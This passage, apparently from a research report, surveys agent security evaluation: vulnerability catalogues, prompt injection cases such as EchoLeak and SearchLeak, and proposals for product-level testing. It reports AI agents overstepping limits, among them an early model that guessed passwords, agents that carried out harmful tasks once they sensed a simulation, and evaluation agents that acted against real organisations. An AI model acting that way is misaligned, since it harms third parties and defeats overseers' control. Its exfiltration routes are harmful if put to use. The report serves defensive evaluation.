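*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 catalogued vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components on the target list of Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Five security researchers traced each attack's path by hand to determine whether it required a language model to act. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were ordinary faults in systems that use a model, and 41 (35%) required the model's participation. The researchers left vulnerabilities out of the 41 when the evidence was insufficient, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

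The 41 fall into five categories:

| What the software did with the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Ran code or expressions that the model wrote | 20 |
| Ran database queries that the model wrote | 7 |
| Carried out tool actions that the model chose | 7 |
| Displayed the output unsafely | 4 |
| Interpreted or passed on the output unsafely | 3 |

In every category, the danger came from other software acting on the model's output. EchoLeak would belong in the fourth category. Catalogues seldom list a model's mistakes by themselves, so the pattern across categories may be weaker evidence for composition than it looks.

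Counting entries also understates the model's importance, because just over half of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than among the ordinary faults.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) started from 295 GitHub security advisories and labelled a random 100 of those that affected software used with language models. An advisory could have several labels. Forty-four involved the supply chain (plugins, libraries and other third-party components), and 18 involved prompt injection. Their counts imply that 13 of those 18 also involved unsafe handling of the model's output or an agent with too much power to act. The underlying coding errors were all of familiar types.

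Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories (2.3%) concerned the text that the model reads. That figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of the problem, because OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attacker also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

These collections use different definitions, so their percentages can't be averaged. Like the 15 cases, they show that many flaws in AI products are in conventional code, and that when the model is involved, its mistake usually causes harm through other software. The collections cover almost only open-source software, but IBM's two tests found similar weaknesses in proprietary products. In the agent-building platform, for instance, one feature let users run their own code without involving the model.

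A better model may not help much if the surrounding software is weak. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a 2026 study, reports attacks on four agents, none of which resisted all of them. When the researchers repeated the attacks on one agent, IronClaw, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, both models carried out most of them without refusing. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials. Newer models might refuse more often.

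### Why nobody can compute a miss rate

Outside researchers' published findings depend on what they choose to study. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Two-thirds dealt with prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks on the model's input, and only 4.7% with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes. Someone who read only the academic literature would conclude that the model is the main weak point, the opposite of what the advisories alone would suggest.

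A few prolific finders can also dominate the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports of agent-related flaws and failures. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action. One research site, Embrace the Red, was the first source for 75 of those 336, and ten sites accounted for about half. A product that interests one of these researchers will seem to have more flaws than one that none of them has examined.

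Reports of flaws are also a poor guide to harm. Kumar and colleagues list 285 disclosures and research demonstrations, of which only five harmed a real person or organisation, compared with 179 of the 202 records that began as real attacks or accidents. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 62 of the 72 incidents with real harm had no attacker; the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. News reports are biased towards visible failures, because a deleted database is hard to overlook, whereas a quiet theft of email may never be discovered. Even so, outside researchers who look only for attacks will miss failures that happen without an attacker.

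Bounty rules and security firms' commercial motives skew the record further. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own employer sells security products for agents.

The largest gap in the evidence is about what developers catch themselves. Microsoft's security guide gives no count of the problems that Casaba found in Copilot. Eykholt and colleagues did not name the products they studied, so readers cannot match their findings to a developer's record. Kumar and colleagues note that effective protections are also seldom reported.

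To calculate a miss rate, one would need the number of flaws a developer caught and the number it didn't. Public disclosures give only part of the second number. Consider two invented developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws before testing | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by the developer | 90 | 10 |
| Left in the released product | 10 | 10 |
| Found and published by outsiders | 5 | 5 |
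| Developer's catch rate | 90% | 50% |

A missed one flaw in ten and B missed half, but the public would see five disclosures from each and might think their testing equally good. The comparison could also mislead if outsiders had examined B's product less thoroughly. If they had found only one in ten of the flaws B missed, five disclosures would mean that B had missed 50.

Duplicate reports could in principle help estimate how many flaws remain, because if two independent searches keep finding the same ones, there are probably few others of that kind left. But usually only developers see the duplicates. Several news stories about one flaw are no substitute, because they all go back to the same discovery.

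### What outsiders seldom can test

Developers find some problems that a researcher with an ordinary account would have little chance of finding. Dangerous capabilities are the clearest example. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, testers need to switch off its safeguards, and they need to do this before release to affect the release decision. Classifiers block an ordinary customer's requests, so the customer can't see what the model could have done. SecureBio's discovery about GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, depended on access to a version without the separate classifiers.

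Outsiders also rarely see how a model behaves during training or inside the company. Anthropic found that Opus 5 attempted illegitimate access in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs from its own staff's work with the model. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, an outsider with similar tasks and permissions would have to examine almost 7,000 outputs for a 50% chance of seeing one case. The early version that guessed passwords was never available to customers, so outsiders could not have reproduced that exact case by testing the released product.

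Developers also have the advantage of scale. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for signs that a test had reached the internet. Outside researchers can't do that, and bounty rules normally forbid them to explore other people's data, so they often can't tell how far a flaw extends or whether anyone has already exploited it.

The division is less strict for open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, and for evaluators with special access. Access also does not guarantee that anyone will find a problem. Anthropic held the records of its models' break-ins for months before anyone searched them for evidence of the break-ins.

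## How evaluations could cover the gaps

Running the existing tests more often would probably have fully exposed only two of the 15 flaws. Six other changes to evaluations could help with the rest. Their costs differ greatly, and developers, government institutes or outside researchers have already tried parts of most of them.

### Testing the product as well as the model

The most direct change is to test the products people use. When UK AISI tested ChatGPT agent, it found configurations in which malicious text never reached a classifier, a fault that no test of the model alone could have revealed. But a product test exposes faulty code only if the testers attack the code. For example, a test that used only hostile web pages would have missed the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome.

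Products take more work to test than models. Their own protections can block testers, which is why OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI. Approval boxes are even harder to test. To find out whether a box protects anyone, a tester has to show it to people who aren't expecting an attack and count how many click "yes". Companies that build on someone else's model would also have to test their own products, and many have far less money for this than OpenAI.

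Developers already do some product testing. Anthropic tests claude.ai for harmful conversations, Microsoft evaluates Copilot with its safety components turned on, and OpenAI says it continuously looks for new injection attacks on its agents in production. Developers would still need to test the model without its safeguards, because such tests can expose faults that the safeguards hide, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra did.

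### Test accounts that look real

Evaluations could use realistic email accounts. Real mailboxes contain old passwords, two people with the same name, and many instructions that colleagues wrote to each other, which makes them harder to handle than a mock inbox with five tidy messages. Realistic accounts would mainly help to find accidental disclosures, like the email that Jarvis handed over unredacted, and to show how serious a known flaw is.

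Testers can do this without real people's data by filling an account with invented documents, putting a unique string in each one, and searching everything that leaves the product for those strings. This would catch a leak even when the agent's final answer looks harmless, as in SearchLeak, though it could miss data that the agent had paraphrased or encoded. Most of the effort goes into making the account convincing. OpenAI has tried to do this with simulated workplace software, and a group of government institutes has described in detail what goes wrong.

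### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by nine members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Singapore, Japan, the European Commission and the UK. The members wanted to learn how to test agents more than to rank models, and the paper doesn't name the models.

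Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, in each of nine languages. The tasks included harmful requests, as well as harmless ones where a file or web page contained planted instructions or the task itself had a hidden risk. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, one of which included a password. Two language models judged each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer, and people then made their own separate judgments.

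The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one about 23%. These figures reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on tasks with a hidden risk, if it couldn't use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but only partly finished them, because they had trouble with the translated tools. The Canadian team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The same problem could affect any prompt injection test, since an agent that can't open a mailbox can't follow malicious instructions in the messages there.

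Average pass rates also hid large differences between types of scenario. In English, the larger model passed 34% of the tasks in which a user maliciously sought private information, but 84% of those in which planted instructions were meant to extract it. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each type of scenario.

The two automated judges were unreliable. One disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge detected that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Newer models may judge better, but these results favour checking what the agent did over relying on another model's judgement.

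All the tools were simulated so that the agents couldn't harm anyone, but this made the tools less realistic. A mock GitHub search, for example, didn't accept a common search format that the agents kept trying to use. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation and carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in real life. Some planted instructions were so unconvincing that the agents copied them as ordinary text.

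UK AISI led the other part, on hacking skills. The institutes ran two openly available models on 119 practice challenges and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process made almost no difference, and neither did removing a single tool. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Faults in the test machines affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so Seah and colleagues advise checking that every task is solvable before trusting a low score.

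They also found that five attempts per task were enough to estimate an average success rate, and that running ten added little. Security testers need more attempts because they are looking for rare failures. Five independent attempts would have had only a 32% chance of revealing Opus 5's one weak spot in computer use.

### Thirty connectors, 4,060 triples

Some flaws appear only when a product runs alongside other software. To find them, a tester could install a hostile browser extension, connect a second company's service, or open a project that starts its own MCP servers. Most public examples of this testing come from outsiders such as Manifold and Forever Security.

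The number of combinations grows quickly as connectors are added. Thirty connectors make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If a developer tested every triple as thoroughly as Anthropic tested coding, with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, it would need 162,400 scenarios and about 32 million attempts. At an hour per scenario, one person working full time would need about 80 years just to write them. AI systems could do much of the writing, but somebody would still have to make sure the scenarios worked.

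Testers therefore have to choose, and Willison's lethal trifecta is a sensible starting point. They can rate each connector by whether strangers can put text in it, how sensitive its data is, and what the agent can do with it. These ratings are invented examples:

| Connector | Text from strangers | Sensitivity of data | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | High | Send messages |
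| Web browsing | Yes | Low | Contact any site |
| Payroll records | No | High | Read only |
| Calendar | Yes, in invitations | Medium | Send invitations |
| Weather service | No | None | Read only |

The mailbox needs thorough testing by itself because it carries strangers' text, holds sensitive data and lets the agent send messages. The combination of payroll and web browsing comes next, since a stranger's text could get the agent to read salaries and send them out, while payroll and weather can be tested later. If ten of the 30 connectors carry strangers' text, ten hold sensitive data and five let the agent send or change something, at most 500 combinations of three connectors contain one of each. Testers could start with those that involve the most sensitive data and the most powerful actions.

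This method depends on knowing what each component can do. SearchLeak sent data out through Bing's image search, which nobody choosing connectors for Copilot would have listed as a way to do that. Testers should include every service the product's page may contact and try some low-ranked combinations at random. If 50 randomly chosen low-ranked combinations revealed no serious fault, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all low-ranked combinations have a serious fault that the test could detect.

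An option that takes less work is to switch on all 30 connectors in one test account and let an adaptive attacker look for the worst route. This makes every pair and triple available at once. The attacker might use only the easiest route, so the testers would have to block each successful route and run the attack again.

### Keeping a test for every disclosed flaw

When an outsider reports a flaw, the developer can write a test that reproduces it and run that test on every later version. The test should also cover related cases. For example, after Varonis put instructions in a link to Copilot Personal, Microsoft could have tried similar links on every Copilot page that accepts a search term. It would probably have found the first step of SearchLeak.

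Work at NIST gives an idea of the effort needed to improve tests for prompt injection. Staff at CAISI, its AI centre, spent several days improving AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for testing AI agents. They fixed bugs in the existing scenarios and added three kinds of attack, which try to make the agent run a stranger's program, steal data in bulk, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent often obeyed, and CAISI published the improvements for others to use.

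Developers can reuse tests of ordinary code on every new version, because a flaw such as a missing check on a click doesn't get harder to detect. Saved injection attacks become less useful as models are exposed to them, as happened with the ART benchmark, so developers need to keep some of these attacks out of training.

Developers already build some tests after their own accidents. OpenAI's message-board test and Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise both began that way.

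### Testing when something other than the model changes

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, but connectors can gain permissions and trusted websites can add features at any time. Retesting after these changes could catch cases like SearchLeak, where data could leak through an allowed service.

Claude for Chrome went through eight releases in less than seven weeks, and a full injection test for each would be excessive. Developers could run quick automatic tests of ordinary code on every release, as many software companies already do, and repeat the injection tests when a connector gains access to new data or new actions. Changes that another company makes to its side of a connection are harder to detect, so developers may have to test important connections on a schedule.

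There is less public evidence of this than of the other changes. A partial example is the appendix on dots that OpenAI added when it launched a new product on an existing model.

### Will prompt injection ever be solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It argued that it had an advantage over outsiders because its automated attacker had access to the agent's private reasoning. The experts in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) more bluntly called the risks "a feature not a bug".

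Seven months later, The Decoder contrasted OpenAI's statement with Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The two are compatible because OpenAI was discussing whether anyone could guarantee safety, while Anthropic measured how often a particular set of attacks worked. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, most tests would record no successes, but an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

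The zero result also depended on safeguards. Without them, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, an earlier model from a cheaper range. Only 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. Newer or more capable models therefore aren't always more resistant. A good score also may not last, since Opus 5 had a higher failure rate on the September edition of Gray Swan's benchmark.

Still, the 2026 results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of OpenAI's statement, that agents would remain easy to hijack. The best models now resist most known attacks, and safeguards stop many of the rest. That may be good enough for a user with little at stake. But some attacks could succeed even with a low failure rate, so it makes sense for a company whose agent can read every employee's mail to plan for one.

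### Measuring what a deceived model could do

The last of the six changes is to assume that an attacker has already hijacked the model. Testers can replace the model with a simple program that does whatever an attacker would want, instead of making thousands of attempts to hijack it. They then record what data leaves the product, which files or accounts change, and whether the product asks the user first.

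With Copilot, such a program could have produced links and images in every notation the page accepted, which would have exposed the gap in the link filter. The testers would also have had to examine each trusted service to find the route through Teams. With ChatGPT agent, specialists could have started inside the product's defences, where the two conventional flaws became dangerous.

This also makes the connector problem more manageable. CAISI's attacks on simulated office tasks also worked in its travel, messaging and banking environments, so testers may not need to invent a new way to hijack the model for every combination. The damage differs between combinations, and a test with a scripted model gives nearly the same result each time it is run. At one minute per triple, testing all 4,060 would take about 68 hours on one machine, although testers would first have to set up the accounts.

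The method has drawbacks. Outsiders usually can't replace the model in a commercial product, so developers would have to run the test or give someone access. It doesn't account for the model's real ability to resist, and a company that acted on the worst result every time might remove features that people need. It also works poorly for harm that consists only of words, such as a false summary.

Parts of this approach are already common. Microsoft prefers rules that guarantee a particular attack will fail, and OpenAI limits what an agent can send to third parties. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites unless the task requires an account. However, developers who published results from this kind of test would have to describe the worst outcome that remained possible, which is less flattering than a 99% resistance score.

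### What official guidance covers

Much recent guidance is about running tests safely. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They also recommend involving outside evaluators.

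These practices would suit an email assistant too, but the guide is mainly about agents that exceed their instructions without being attacked. The agencies treat the actions of an agent hijacked through prompt injection as instructed, so such attacks fall outside their main definition of an incident.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, also doesn't cover products in ordinary use. But it recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and testers need this information to rank connectors. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

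NIST's January 2025 advice on agent hijacking is closer to what product testers need. It recommends designing attacks for the system under test, repeating each attempt, and reporting results separately for each harmful task.

CAISI's request for advice on securing agents drew over 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. Shared terms could prevent confusion such as Manifold's description of forged clicks as prompt injection. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies on practices that might later become formal standards, but the institute does not intend to make them compulsory.

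### Secrecy, attackers and accidents

Developers' product security teams may already do much of this work without publishing it. Microsoft hired Casaba to test Copilot, and Anthropic knew about the weak boundary in Claude for Chrome before LayerX reported it. Outsiders can't tell how many flaws such work prevents, but the flaws described here still reached customers, so the private reviews either missed them or didn't lead to a timely fix. If the reviews are thorough, publishing a list of what they cover would take little work.

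Detailed results can help attackers, which is why OpenAI withheld the details of its red-teaming for ChatGPT agent. The text of a working attack should stay private at least until there is a fix. A list of the connectors tested, with the number of scenarios and breaches, is much less useful to an attacker, though it also reveals what nobody has tested. The list still seems worth publishing, because an attacker with an ordinary account can already try any connector, while most customers have no practical way to test them all. The developer could give the more sensitive details to evaluators such as METR.

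The strongest objection concerns realistic environments. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that the institute's agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mistakes in some of the tasks made it seem that there was no permitted solution, which may have encouraged the agents to look for a forbidden one. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the actions had begun three days earlier.

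The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, about two months after the incident, after making the security changes it had promised.

Most product tests don't need an open internet connection or a model with its safeguards off. Testers can run the released version of an email assistant with an invented mailbox, on a closed network with simulated websites. That would contain most accidents, but the simulations would lack the flaws of the real services, including the one in Teams that EchoLeak used to send data out.
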